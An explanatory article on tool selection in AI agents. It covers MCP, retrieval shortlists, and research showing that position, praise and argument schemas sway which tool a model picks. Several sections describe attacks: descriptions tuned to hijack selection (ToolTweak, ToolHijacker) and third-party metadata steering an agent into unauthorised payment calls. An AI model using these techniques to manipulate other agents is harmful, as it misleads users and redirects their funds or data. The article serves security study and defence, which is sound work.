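# Tool selection in AI agents: how it can be steered and how to secure it

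## How an agent chooses a tool

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model itself only produces text, so to send an email or pay a bill it needs tools, which are functions the program can run. At each step, the model chooses a tool, which is called tool selection, and writes the tool's name and inputs. The program then runs the tool.

The model chooses a tool mostly from short texts about the available tools, usually written by the companies and developers who supply them. Anyone who can edit those texts, or add to or reorder the list of tools, can change what the agent does without changing any tool's code. Developers routinely do this to make agents work better, but attackers can do it too, so securing an agent includes securing how it chooses tools.

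For example, a small company might have an office assistant that staff use through a chat window. The mail provider supplies the assistant's `search_mail` and `send_email` tools. The company's IT staff run a file service with `search_files` and `read_file`. A calendar vendor supplies `create_event`, and a payment firm supplies `get_payee` and `pay_invoice`. Someone in accounts added `convert_currency` from a public directory of tools, and nobody at the company knows who maintains that tool.

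### The agent loop

Suppose an employee types, "Pay Harlow Print's March invoice and put the payment date in my calendar." The host, the program that runs the agent, builds the model's input from this request and the tools' metadata, which includes each tool's name, its description, and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that here names `search_files` and gives "Harlow Print March invoice" as the search term. No search has run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

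The host reads the call, runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, including the tool metadata. The model can then write a call to `read_file`, followed by calls to `get_payee`, `pay_invoice` and `create_event`. When a reply contains no tool call, the host ends the loop and shows the reply to the employee. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop in five steps for developers to implement. There too, a single reply may contain several calls.

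Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, put the loop into symbols. Slightly simplified, step $t$ is

$$a_t \sim \pi(m_t, D), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathrm{Exec}(a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, a_t, y_{t+1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's memory (the request, plus earlier calls and their results) and $D$ is the set of visible tool descriptions. The model $\pi$ samples its next action $a_t$ from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different calls on different runs. If the action is a tool call, the environment executes it and returns an output $y_{t+1}$, and $f$ adds the action and the output to the memory. $D$ has no step subscript because the model sees the same descriptions at every step.

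### Where the tools come from

The office assistant's host gets its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). When the MCP project released the current version in July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol 2026).

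The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among servers, clients and hosts. A server offers tools and may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. The client gets the server's tool definitions by sending a `tools/list` request. When the model writes a tool call, the client forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` request.

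Under one of the protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation limits what data reaches the servers. But the host collects tool definitions from all of them and may put them into one context, where the currency converter's description sits a few lines from the payment firm's. The converter's server cannot read the payment firm's data, but its description can still affect how the model uses the payment tools.

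The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the server should then notify subscribed clients. For this reason, Microsoft's *MCP best practices* advises developers not to hardcode tool names. The list may also depend on the caller's credentials, so a reviewer using a different account may see different tools from those the agent gets. The description that the company read when it installed the converter may therefore differ from the one the model receives today, and a company needs rules for accepting such changes.

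### What the model reads about a tool

A definition of `pay_invoice` in MCP's format might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay a supplier's invoice from the company account. Call get_payee first to confirm the account number.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The supplier's ID, from get_payee"
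      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount to pay, in euros"
      }
    },
    "required": ["payee_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, compared MCP with OpenAI's function calling and two popular developer frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and found that all of them give the model each tool's name, description and argument schema. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research indicating that models choose a tool mainly by its name and description. A reviewer should still check the schema, because each argument in it can have its own description, which is more free text from the same provider.

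The tool's definition does not include the code that makes the payment. The model cannot verify from the metadata alone whether a payment is reversible, whether the server keeps a copy of the invoice, or whether the function matches its description. The model gets a result after the call, but that also comes from the provider's server.

MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool, for instance to mark it as read-only or destructive. The server provides these annotations itself, so a client can't tell from a "read-only" label on `convert_currency` whether the tool is actually read-only. The protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

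Where this text appears in the input also matters. OpenAI injects function definitions into the system message, which normally carries the developer's standing instructions. By October 2025 Anthropic had documented a similar template that puts the tool definitions before the developer's own system prompt. A stranger's description of a currency converter can therefore appear next to the developer's rules for handling payments.

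### From a pool of tools to one tool

Eight hundred tools may not fit into a model's input, and much smaller sets already add cost and reduce accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions alone for a typical set-up with five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) take up about 55,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the company's models get worse at picking the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are available. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, as a soft limit. Hosts with many tools therefore select in two stages. A retriever first cuts the pool, which is all the tools the agent could use, down to a shortlist, and the model then picks from it.

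Shi, Yuan and colleagues formalise these stages in nearly the same way as Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. Let $q$ be the request and $T$ the pool. An encoder $f_q$ turns the request into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and an encoder $f_d$ does the same for each tool's text. The retriever scores each tool $t$ by how closely the two vectors align, often with the cosine of the angle between them:

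$$s(q,t) = \frac{f_q(q)\cdot f_d(t)}{\lVert f_q(q)\rVert\,\lVert f_d(t)\rVert}$$

It keeps the $k$ tools with the highest scores, and the model $L$ chooses among those:

$$S_k(q) = \operatorname*{Top\text{-}k}_{t\in T}\; s(q,t), \qquad t^{*} = L\big(q, S_k(q)\big) \in S_k(q)$$

Suppose the retriever compares five of the assistant's tools for the first half of the employee's request, "Pay Harlow Print's March invoice", with $k = 3$. The scores in the table are invented. The last column shows the effect of the developer changing the converter's description from "Convert an amount between currencies" to "Convert invoice and payment amounts between currencies".

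| Tool | Score at first | Score after the converter's new description |
|---|---|---|
| `pay_invoice` | 0.81 (shortlisted) | 0.81 (shortlisted) |
| `search_mail` | 0.52 (shortlisted) | 0.52 (shortlisted) |
| `search_files` | 0.44 (shortlisted) | 0.44 |
| `convert_currency` | 0.37 | 0.58 (shortlisted) |
| `create_event` | 0.23 | 0.23 |

At first the model can choose `pay_invoice`, `search_mail` or `search_files`, but not `convert_currency`, however good that tool is, because neither its name nor its schema is in the input. After the edit, `convert_currency` ranks second and `search_files` drops out, although nobody changed the file service. If the invoice is in the shared files, the model now has no tool to find it.

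The new description is truthful, and its author may never have heard of the file service. The converter only needed to score above 0.44, the lowest score on the shortlist. Raising $k$ to 4 would let both tools in, but it would also lengthen the input and give the model one more tool to choose from.

Yeon and colleagues count a selection as a failure if the shortlist contains no satisfactory tool, and also if the model passes over a satisfactory one. The chance of success is then a product. With $G$ for the event that the shortlist contains at least one satisfactory tool,

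$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(G)\times\Pr(\text{the model picks a satisfactory tool}\mid G)$$

If the retriever returns a suitable tool 90% of the time, and the model then picks a suitable one 80% of the time, the agent succeeds 72% of the time. A better model improves only the second rate. Someone testing an agent needs to measure the two rates separately, or they won't know whether to fix the retriever or the model.

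Deployed systems don't always follow the formulas. A host with few tools can skip retrieval and show the model every tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* recommends switching to on-demand search once the tool definitions fill a set share of the model's context, and gives 1% to 5% as an example. Some retrievers match keywords instead of comparing vectors, and others use a second, smaller model to pick the tools.

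In Anthropic's tool search, the main model writes the search query, gets up to five matches by default, and chooses among the tools it has found. The search covers tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions, so all of that text can affect retrieval. A tool missing from one shortlist can still be found if the model searches again with different words. But when a shortlist already has three plausible tools, the model has little sign that a better one is missing.

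The shortlist is also a weaker security boundary than the formula suggests. When tool search is on, the grammar that restricts Anthropic's models to valid calls still covers every tool, including those the model has not yet found. A company that relies on the shortlist to block a tool should check that its host refuses calls to tools that are not on the shortlist.

### Four decisions in one loop

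The model decides whether to call a tool at all, which one to pick from the list, in what order to make several calls, and when to stop.

Many requests need no tool. If the employee asks what a pro forma invoice is, the model can answer from its training. By default, OpenAI's models may call zero, one or several functions in a turn, but a developer can require at least one call, force a particular function or forbid calls. Shi, Yuan and colleagues study a prompt that tells the model to choose exactly one tool. Such a set-up can show which tool the model picks when it has to pick one, but not how often it would have done better to call none.

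The model usually chooses the order of its tool calls one step at a time as the loop runs, and need not plan them at the start. In the Harlow Print case, it should look up the payee before it pays, but the only instruction to do so in its input may be the second sentence of the `pay_invoice` description. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, unless the host stops it first. The agent will leave the calendar entry undone if it stops too early, and may pay the invoice twice if it continues too long.

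Descriptions can affect all four decisions because they are in the input when the model makes each one. The sentence "Use only for invoices that a manager has approved" affects whether the model calls `pay_invoice`. "Pays any supplier" affects which tool it picks, "Call get_payee first" affects the order, and "After paying, always send a receipt with send_email" keeps the loop going for another step. The last two also affect the use of other tools, and all four could be honest instructions from a careful provider. Similarly, when tools store data between calls, MCP's guidance recommends that the server's developer state in a description how long the data will last, so that the model can take this into account.

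Text in a tool's output can steer an agent only after the agent has called the tool, whereas the tool's description is present before the first call and stays for the whole task. Shi, Wang and colleagues point out that a tool can therefore redirect an agent that never calls it. Searching for tools on demand reduces this risk, because a tool's description enters the model's input only when a search returns it. The description then stays in the conversation, where the model can read it at every later step.

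### Who can influence the choice

Yeon and colleagues name three sources of variation in tool selection: the pool, the shortlist and the wording of the metadata. List order and the host's settings also affect selection. Faghih and colleagues found that position alone can change which of two identical tools an agent chooses. The host's settings can remove the choice entirely.

| Point of influence | What it determines | Who normally holds it | An attacker's way in |
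|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Which tools the agent could ever use | The registry that lists tools; the host developer or user who connects servers | Publish a tool and wait for someone to add it |
| Shortlist | Which tools reach the model for this choice | The host developer, through the retriever and $k$; providers, through their wording | Match likely requests closely, or publish many near-copies |
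| Wording | How each tool compares with the others, and any instructions in its text | The provider; the host developer, if the host rewrites descriptions | Act as a provider, or take over a provider's server |
| List order | Each tool's position in the model's input | Each server for its own tools; the host across servers | Depends on how the host sorts |
| Host settings | Which calls the host requires, forbids, or submits for approval | The host developer, sometimes the user | Usually none without breaking into the host |

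A registry is a public directory where providers publish tools, like the one that supplied the currency converter. The table has no row for attackers because they usually take on one of the listed roles. The provider's role is the easiest to take on, since in an open registry it requires little more than publishing an entry.

Users have more influence than the table shows. They write the request, $q$ in every formula above, so an employee who types "settle" instead of "pay" may get a different shortlist. They may also be the last check before a payment goes out, because MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

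MCP recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time, which lets hosts reuse cached lists and reduces processing. If being listed first gives a tool an advantage, a fixed order gives that advantage to the same tool on every request, while a random order would spread it among the tools.

A developer can influence an agent's choice of a tool without having access to that tool. The converter's developer has no account with the payment firm and no key to the company's money. The host holds those credentials and uses them whenever it executes a `pay_invoice` call. If the converter's description leads the model to write such a call, the payment firm receives a valid request from an authorised customer, and its access controls will let the request through. Changing the firm's passwords would not prevent this. But unlike a thief with a stolen payment key, the developer can only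 cause calls to tools that the host has connected, with whatever permissions those tools have, and the host can still refuse to run them.

Developers also use the same techniques in ordinary tool design. Anthropic advises them to put keywords in descriptions that match how users describe their tasks, as the converter's developer did in the worked example. OpenAI recommends writing detailed descriptions and checking whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets, which it calls the "intern test". Shi, Wang and colleagues accept that legitimate providers tune their descriptions so that agents will find their tools.

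Preference manipulation means wording a tool's metadata so that an agent picks it over tools that are as good or better. A reviewer often cannot recognise this from the text alone. For example, "Use this tool for all invoice payments" is sound guidance if the company has only one payment tool, but it steers the agent away from a safer option if the company also has a tool that checks the payee's account number before sending money.

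## Measuring how wording and order sway the choice

An experiment can show how strongly a tool's description influences an agent to choose it, which is rarely clear from reading the description. The tester gives a model a request and two tools that do the same job. The tester then changes one feature of one tool, such as a sentence in its description, and counts how often the model picks that tool. Because the tools are equally good, an uneven count must come from the changed feature, the order of the list, or chance.

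### The paired test

Suppose the company with the office assistant has two interchangeable payment tools, and the provider of one adds a sentence of praise to that tool's description. A tester sends the model 100 payment requests with the praised tool listed first, then the same 100 with it listed last. The counts below are invented.

| List order | Picks of the praised tool | Picks of the plain tool |
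|---|---|---|
| Praised tool first | 90 | 10 |
| Praised tool second | 30 | 70 |

The praised tool gets 90% of the picks when it is at the top of the list and 30% when it is at the bottom, so moving it to the top raises its share by 60 points. Over both orders it gets 60%, ten points above an even split. A tester who ran only one order would mistake an effect that comes mostly from position for an effect of wording, and would conclude either that praise wins 90% of the choices or that it makes the model less likely to pick a tool.

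Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, separate the two effects with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choices among options. For two tools, let $\beta$ be what the praise adds to the log-odds of a pick, and $\gamma$ what first place adds. The invented counts then give

$$\ln\frac{90}{10} = \beta+\gamma \approx 2.20, \qquad \ln\frac{30}{70} = \beta-\gamma \approx -0.85$$

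so $\beta \approx 0.67$ and $\gamma \approx 1.52$. Praise roughly doubles the odds of a pick, and first place multiplies them by about 4.6. A tester with only one order has one equation and two unknowns, and more trials in the same order won't help. For longer lists, testers rotate or shuffle the tools so that each one appears in every position about equally often.

### What one added sentence can do

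The order effect in real models can be larger than in the invented example. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same description and arguments. The model used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. If the researchers had always put an edited tool first, an edit with no effect would have seemed to make GPT-4.1 use that tool almost six times as often as the unedited one.

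The researchers took their cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether models call functions with the right arguments. Each case has one request and the one function needed to answer it. They copied the function, added a 1 or a 2 to each name, and edited one of the two descriptions. They ran 258 cases with the two functions in both orders, which gave 516 trials for each edit.

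Each copy's score is its correct usage rate, the share of cases in which the model calls that copy at least once with correct arguments and never with wrong ones. The model could call both copies, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. The table gives the edited copy's rate divided by the original's, for one version of each edit.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
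| Assertive sentence (most effective, call whenever possible) | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Longer description | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Shorter description | 1.02 | 0.93 |
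| Added translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

Each of the assertive sentence's two parts increases usage on its own. On GPT-4.1, the edited copy was used 4.4 times as often as the original when its description claimed, in a way the model cannot check, that it was "the most effective function for this purpose". It was used 3.0 times as often when the only addition was the instruction that it "should be called whenever possible". With both parts, the edited copy had a correct usage rate of 78.3%, compared with 10.5% for the original.

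Accuracy barely changed across the edits, with GPT-4.1 using at least one of the copies correctly in about 78% to 81% of cases. A company that tracks only whether its agent completes tasks could therefore miss a large shift from one provider to another.

Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits with each other on ten models, using 1,316 trials per pairing. The assertive sentence worked on all ten, but its effect varied. On ToolACE-2-8B, an open model built for function calling, tools with the sentence were used about twice as often as their rivals on average. On OpenAI's o4-mini, they were used more than 17 times as often. When the alternative was the unedited description, o4-mini used the assertive copy in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model, working through a problem before answering evidently doesn't protect a model from this kind of text.

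On the same model, o4-mini, the effects don't simply add up. The combined edit includes the assertive sentence but beat the original by only 45.4% to 37.8%. The OpenAI models responded more than others to the maintenance claim, and several open models responded more to usage examples. A reviewer therefore can't judge a description's influence by counting its promotional phrases, and a result from one model may not hold after the host switches to another.

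### A measure of bias for longer lists

Real competing tools have different names, schemas and authors, so a test with two copies of one function is artificial. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services, and sorted them into 10 groups of five. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. The researchers wrote 100 requests for each group with GPT-4's help and checked by hand that the requests did not favour one provider. Seven models answered every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. A model could write a short chain of reasoning before making at most one call.

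With five equivalent tools, an unbiased model would give each of them 20% of its picks. The researchers measure the distance from that even split by total variation. If a group has $K$ tools and tool $i$ gets a share $P_i$ of the picks,

$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Suppose the shares are 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The first tool is 0.4 above its even share and each of the others is 0.1 below, so

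$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.4+0.1+0.1+0.1+0.1) = 0.4$$

This means 40% of the picks would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The formula divides by two because each moved pick narrows two gaps, one at the tool that loses it and one at the tool that gains it. The highest possible value is $1-1/K$, which is 0.8 for five tools but 0.5 for two, so scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

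The same formula gives position bias if $P_i$ is the share of picks that go to position $i$. A model that always picks the first tool scores 0 for tool bias, because rotation spreads its picks evenly across the tools, and 0.8 for position bias. A model that always picks the same tool gets the reverse scores. Blankenstein and colleagues also report the average of the two scores, but it is 0.4 for both models, so it doesn't show which bias a model has.

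| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

The models relied on order mostly in groups where no tool stood out. Choosing at random among the suitable tools sharply reduced both biases. A strong preference among seemingly equivalent tools does the user no harm unless the favoured tool is slower, more expensive or less trustworthy than its description suggests. Most of the models favoured the same tools, with GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA as the main exceptions, so a provider whose tool is favoured by one model has a fair chance of having it favoured by others.

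### Why models prefer some tools

Blankenstein and colleagues looked for causes in three ways. They first compared each tool's share of picks with seven of its features. The best predictor was how closely the tool's description matched the requests in meaning, though the correlation was a modest 0.41 for Qwen3 and weaker for GPT-4.1 mini. Counts of promotional words predicted almost nothing. All seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation in every model.

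They also scrambled parts of the metadata and measured how far the picks moved, again by total variation. Replacing all tool and argument descriptions with random text moved 45% of Gemini's picks. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved 42%. Changing names moved fewer picks, and less predictably. Scrambling the tool and argument descriptions also made the picks more uneven, so some of the models' preferences must rest on cues the researchers did not identify.

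In the third experiment, the researchers left the metadata unchanged and trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of picks rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with nearly all of the gain in the first third of the training. Material that a provider publishes elsewhere could thus affect the choice if it ends up in a model's training data, and no review of the tool's description would find it. The service's share remained well below the 20% that an even split would give, so exposure explains only part of the bias.

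The weak result for promotional words is compatible with the sevenfold effect of the assertive sentence because the two studies measured different things. The 50 real tools differ in many ways besides promotional wording, and those differences can easily hide a moderate effect. Measuring the effect of praise alone requires holding the rest of the description fixed.

### Praise without information

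Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, did this in a preregistered study, which means that the hypotheses and the analysis were fixed before the main data came in. Each trial gave GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini one request and two tools, and the model had to call exactly one. Both descriptions had the same functional core. One could also carry praise, a checkable specification, or both, and neutral filler kept the lengths similar. The praise came in four kinds:

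- superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool")
- popularity (a claim that many people who build agents like the tool)
- authority ("Vouched for by well-known software architects")
- promised outcomes ("Leave your users delighted")

A script confirmed that none of the phrases contained numbers, units or words about capabilities, so the phrases gave the model no information for judging whether a tool suited the task.

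All four kinds of praise together raised nano's picks of the praised tool from 53% to 96% and mini's from 47% to 90%. A single superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, while a specification such as "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" added 28 and 40. A checkable fact thus had about as much effect as calling the tool world-class, and on nano it had clearly less effect than all four kinds combined.

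With identical descriptions, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's on both models. Order and praise also interacted. On nano, a plain tool facing an equally plain rival got about 76% of the picks when listed first and 29% when listed second. Stacked praise raised these shares to roughly 94% and 98%. Praise therefore added about 18 points in first place and about 69 in second, so the average of 44 points describes neither position. The simple logit model above assumes that wording multiplies the odds by the same factor in both positions, but the factor here was about 5 in first place and 130 in second. A tester should report results for each order separately as well as combined.

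### When praise beats fitness for the task

In another set of trials, the praised tool could not do the job. When it did not cover the right region or language, neither model ever chose it, whether or not its description included praise. For example, neither model chose a weather tool limited to the United States for a forecast in Nairobi.

Numeric limits were different. When the praised tool's limit was too small for the task, stacked praise raised nano's picks of it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. These are nano's results for the four task types:

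| Task | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Picks of the praised tool, without praise | With stacked praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Invite 40 attendees | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 recipients | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |

The file task requires converting between megabytes and gigabytes, and nano got it wrong half the time even without praise. In the search task, the shortfall is small. Wang suggests that the unit conversion and the small shortfall make the comparison harder, but four task types are too few to establish the cause. Praise swayed nano less when the limits were listed in structured fields.

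For the office assistant, the obvious numeric limit is a spending cap. An agent that has to pay a €12,000 invoice might choose a well-praised tool with a €10,000 cap. The payment would probably fail, and someone would notice. A tool that silently cuts its search results to five is more dangerous, because the agent may continue as if it had seen all the results.

Praise had little effect on how often the models picked tools that asked for unnecessary access to data. Nano picked them about 3 points more often, and mini's rate didn't rise at all. But the request in those trials specified that no personal data was needed, which real users seldom mention.

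Wang's planned test pooled numeric limits with coverage limits, and it met its criterion on mini but not on nano. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data. Wang also kept three task areas sealed until the analysis was final, then ran them once. In those areas, stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise passed the significance test, but with so few trials the test could only have detected effects of at least roughly 16 to 26 points. All the preregistered results are provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise phrases contain no factual claims.

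### Differences among models

An earlier, exploratory part of Wang's work tested more models, five in all. Each chose between a tool with a neutral description and one with a longer description full of sales language, some of which mentioned capabilities. The task areas were picked because they had shown large effects, so the effect sizes are not typical, but all five models favored the sales-heavy tool. DeepSeek-V3 chose it in 95% of trials, o4-mini in 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. A "Sponsored" label reduced the effect in four of the five models.

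Claude looks much more resistant to persuasive wording than the other models, but part of that comes from its preference for a position. Given two neutral descriptions, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, whereas Claude picked the second in 79%. If a model always picks the same position, every edit scores exactly 50% when the tester averages the two orders, however persuasive the edit is. In the two task areas where Claude had no clear preference for a position, it chose the tool with the sales-heavy description 89% of the time. A score near 50% can therefore mean either that wording has no effect or that the order of the tools hides its effect, and testers can tell which only from the separate results for each order.

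Claude's preference for the tool listed second did not appear in another study. Li and colleagues tested the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August and September 2026 on a task that involved placing an order. It picked the first tool every time when the two tools differed only in name, or only in how fully their descriptions explained the arguments. The two studies used different tasks, and only Wang forced the model to call a tool, but neither study tested which difference mattered. Developers therefore have to measure a model's order preference in the host where it will run.

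### Newer models and more realistic tasks

The tests by Faghih, Blankenstein and their colleagues used models that are now old, and Wang's preregistered trials used two small ones. Wang also required exactly one call per request, so a model that would otherwise have hesitated was still recorded as having a preference. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 similar tools from two providers and found that it often asked the user when allowed to.

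Li and colleagues allowed the models not to call a tool, but the models nearly always called one. Besides Claude, they tested GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. In the order-placing task, when two tools differed only in their names, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials.

The strongest influence the researchers found was the argument schema. Among 367,174 MCP tools from five registries, they counted 169 distinct entries called `send_email`, with 78 different sets of arguments. In the experiment, renaming one tool's `to` argument to `recipient_id` cut its share of picks to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it to `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests an internal identifier, while the user had supplied an email address. When the researchers gave the argument the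 same short explanation in both tools, the difference almost disappeared. A provider can gain or lose traffic through the argument schema, which many reviewers would skip.

Two of their results suggest that tests on near-identical tools overstate the role of order. When the tools differed in name, description and schema, as real competing tools do, the schema affected the choice more than position did in the four models with precise estimates. When the request was to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a `cc` argument, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. This fits Wang's finding about coverage limits, that wording and order can affect the choice most when nothing in the request clearly rules a tool out.

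Li and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, which may have made order matter more. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models, and models told to think step by step, depend much less on answer order in multiple-choice questions. It is less clear whether this holds for tools, because BiasBusters allowed a short chain of reasoning and still found strong position bias. However, its larger Qwen3 models were less biased overall than the smaller ones.

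The studies so far test only a single choice. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) ran eight models through 120 tasks in a full agent loop, with flawed tools planted among the genuine ones. On average per task, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls went to planted tools, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 37.8% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Strong models avoided most kinds of planted tool, such as those with outdated data or with arguments the agent could not fill in. They were most often misled by tools with exaggerated claims about their abilities. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 skipped the ordinary converter and called `advanced_convert_units`, which advertised "research-grade" ability.

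The loop also gave models a chance to recover. After calling a planted tool, Opus 4.8 later called a correct one in 82% of its affected tasks, of which there were only 11, and Llama did so in 18% of its own. A wrong first pick does less harm when the agent can notice it and try again, but the agent may not be able to do that if the first call makes a payment or sends an email.

The harm from a bad choice is hard to measure with identical or invented tools. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran all of them beforehand to record which questions each could answer. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol then chose among the tools, which were listed in random order for every question. With the vendors' own descriptions, the agents chose a tool that could answer the question 89% of the time on Amazon,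 compared with 28% for a random choice. Current agents can evidently choose well when descriptions differ in informative ways.

Tang and colleagues then let other AI agents, acting as sellers, rewrite the descriptions solely to get their own tools picked more often. With four of the five seller models, the buying agents succeeded as often as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other's claims until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. The buying agents relied on list position instead, and their success rate on Amazon dropped to about 30%. Between a quarter and two fifths of the picks went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

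The buying agents in that market saw only descriptions of up to 300 characters under random code names, without the vendor names or argument schemas a real host would supply. Since schemas had the largest effect in Li and colleagues' tests, agents that could read them might have distinguished between more of the tools.

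## Testing against descriptions written to win the selection

A provider who adds a sentence of praise to a description makes one guess about what a model will favour. A more determined provider can measure how often a model picks the tool, rewrite the description, measure again and keep the best version. Let $Q$ be a set of sample requests, $T$ the competing tools and $t_d$ the provider's tool with description $d$. The provider looks for the $d$ that maximises the tool's share of picks,

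$$\hat p(d) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[L(q,\,T\cup\{t_d\}) = t_d\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model $L$ picks the provider's tool and as 0 otherwise.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the description is true. The provider doesn't need to know why a wording works, so the search can exploit preferences that nobody has identified. Searching also makes the result harder to measure, because the best of many versions looks better than it is. If ten versions each have a true share of 20% and the provider tries each on 100 requests, the best one will typically get about 26% by chance. A fair measurement needs requests that weren't used in the search.

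### How much feedback adds

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a search on 10 tasks, each with five real tools and 100 requests. For each tool in turn, a language model rewrote the name and description over up to ten rounds. After each round, the model was given the share of requests that had gone to that tool. The researchers kept the argument schema fixed and shuffled the order of the tools. For comparison, they added one fixed block of praise to the original descriptions, based on the edits that Faghih and colleagues had tried. The table shows the average share of picks.

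| Model | Original description | Tuned name and description | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

Tuning quadrupled the share on DeepSeek, but the fixed praise did better on the other five models. Most of the gain from tuning came with the first rewrite, although later rounds added as many as 20 points on DeepSeek. Sneh and colleagues scored each tool's best version on the same requests that had guided the search, so their figures are probably a little high. This could explain only a few points of the sixty-point gain on DeepSeek.

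The provider in these runs could see the competing tools and a sample of the requests. When it could see neither and had only usage statistics, the tuned tools still got about 60% of DeepSeek's picks.

### Attacking an agent from outside

Many attackers will not even have usage statistics. Shi, Yuan and colleagues designed their attack, ToolHijacker, for someone who can publish a tool but cannot see or query the agent. The attacker knows which task to target, such as paying invoices, and the public format for tool definitions, but not the users' requests, the tool pool, the retriever, the shortlist's length or the model. The attacker tunes the description on a stand-in agent, built from invented requests, sample tools and an available model, and publishes the result.

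Shi and colleagues tried this on seven tasks from each of two benchmarks, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They tuned each description on five requests and tested it on 100 others. With Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in, GPT-4o picked the attacker's tool for 96.43% of the MetaTool requests and 85.14% of the ToolBench requests. Their conference slides list slightly different figures, 96.7% and 88.2%. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from 83% to nearly 100% on MetaTool and from 78% to 93% on ToolBench.

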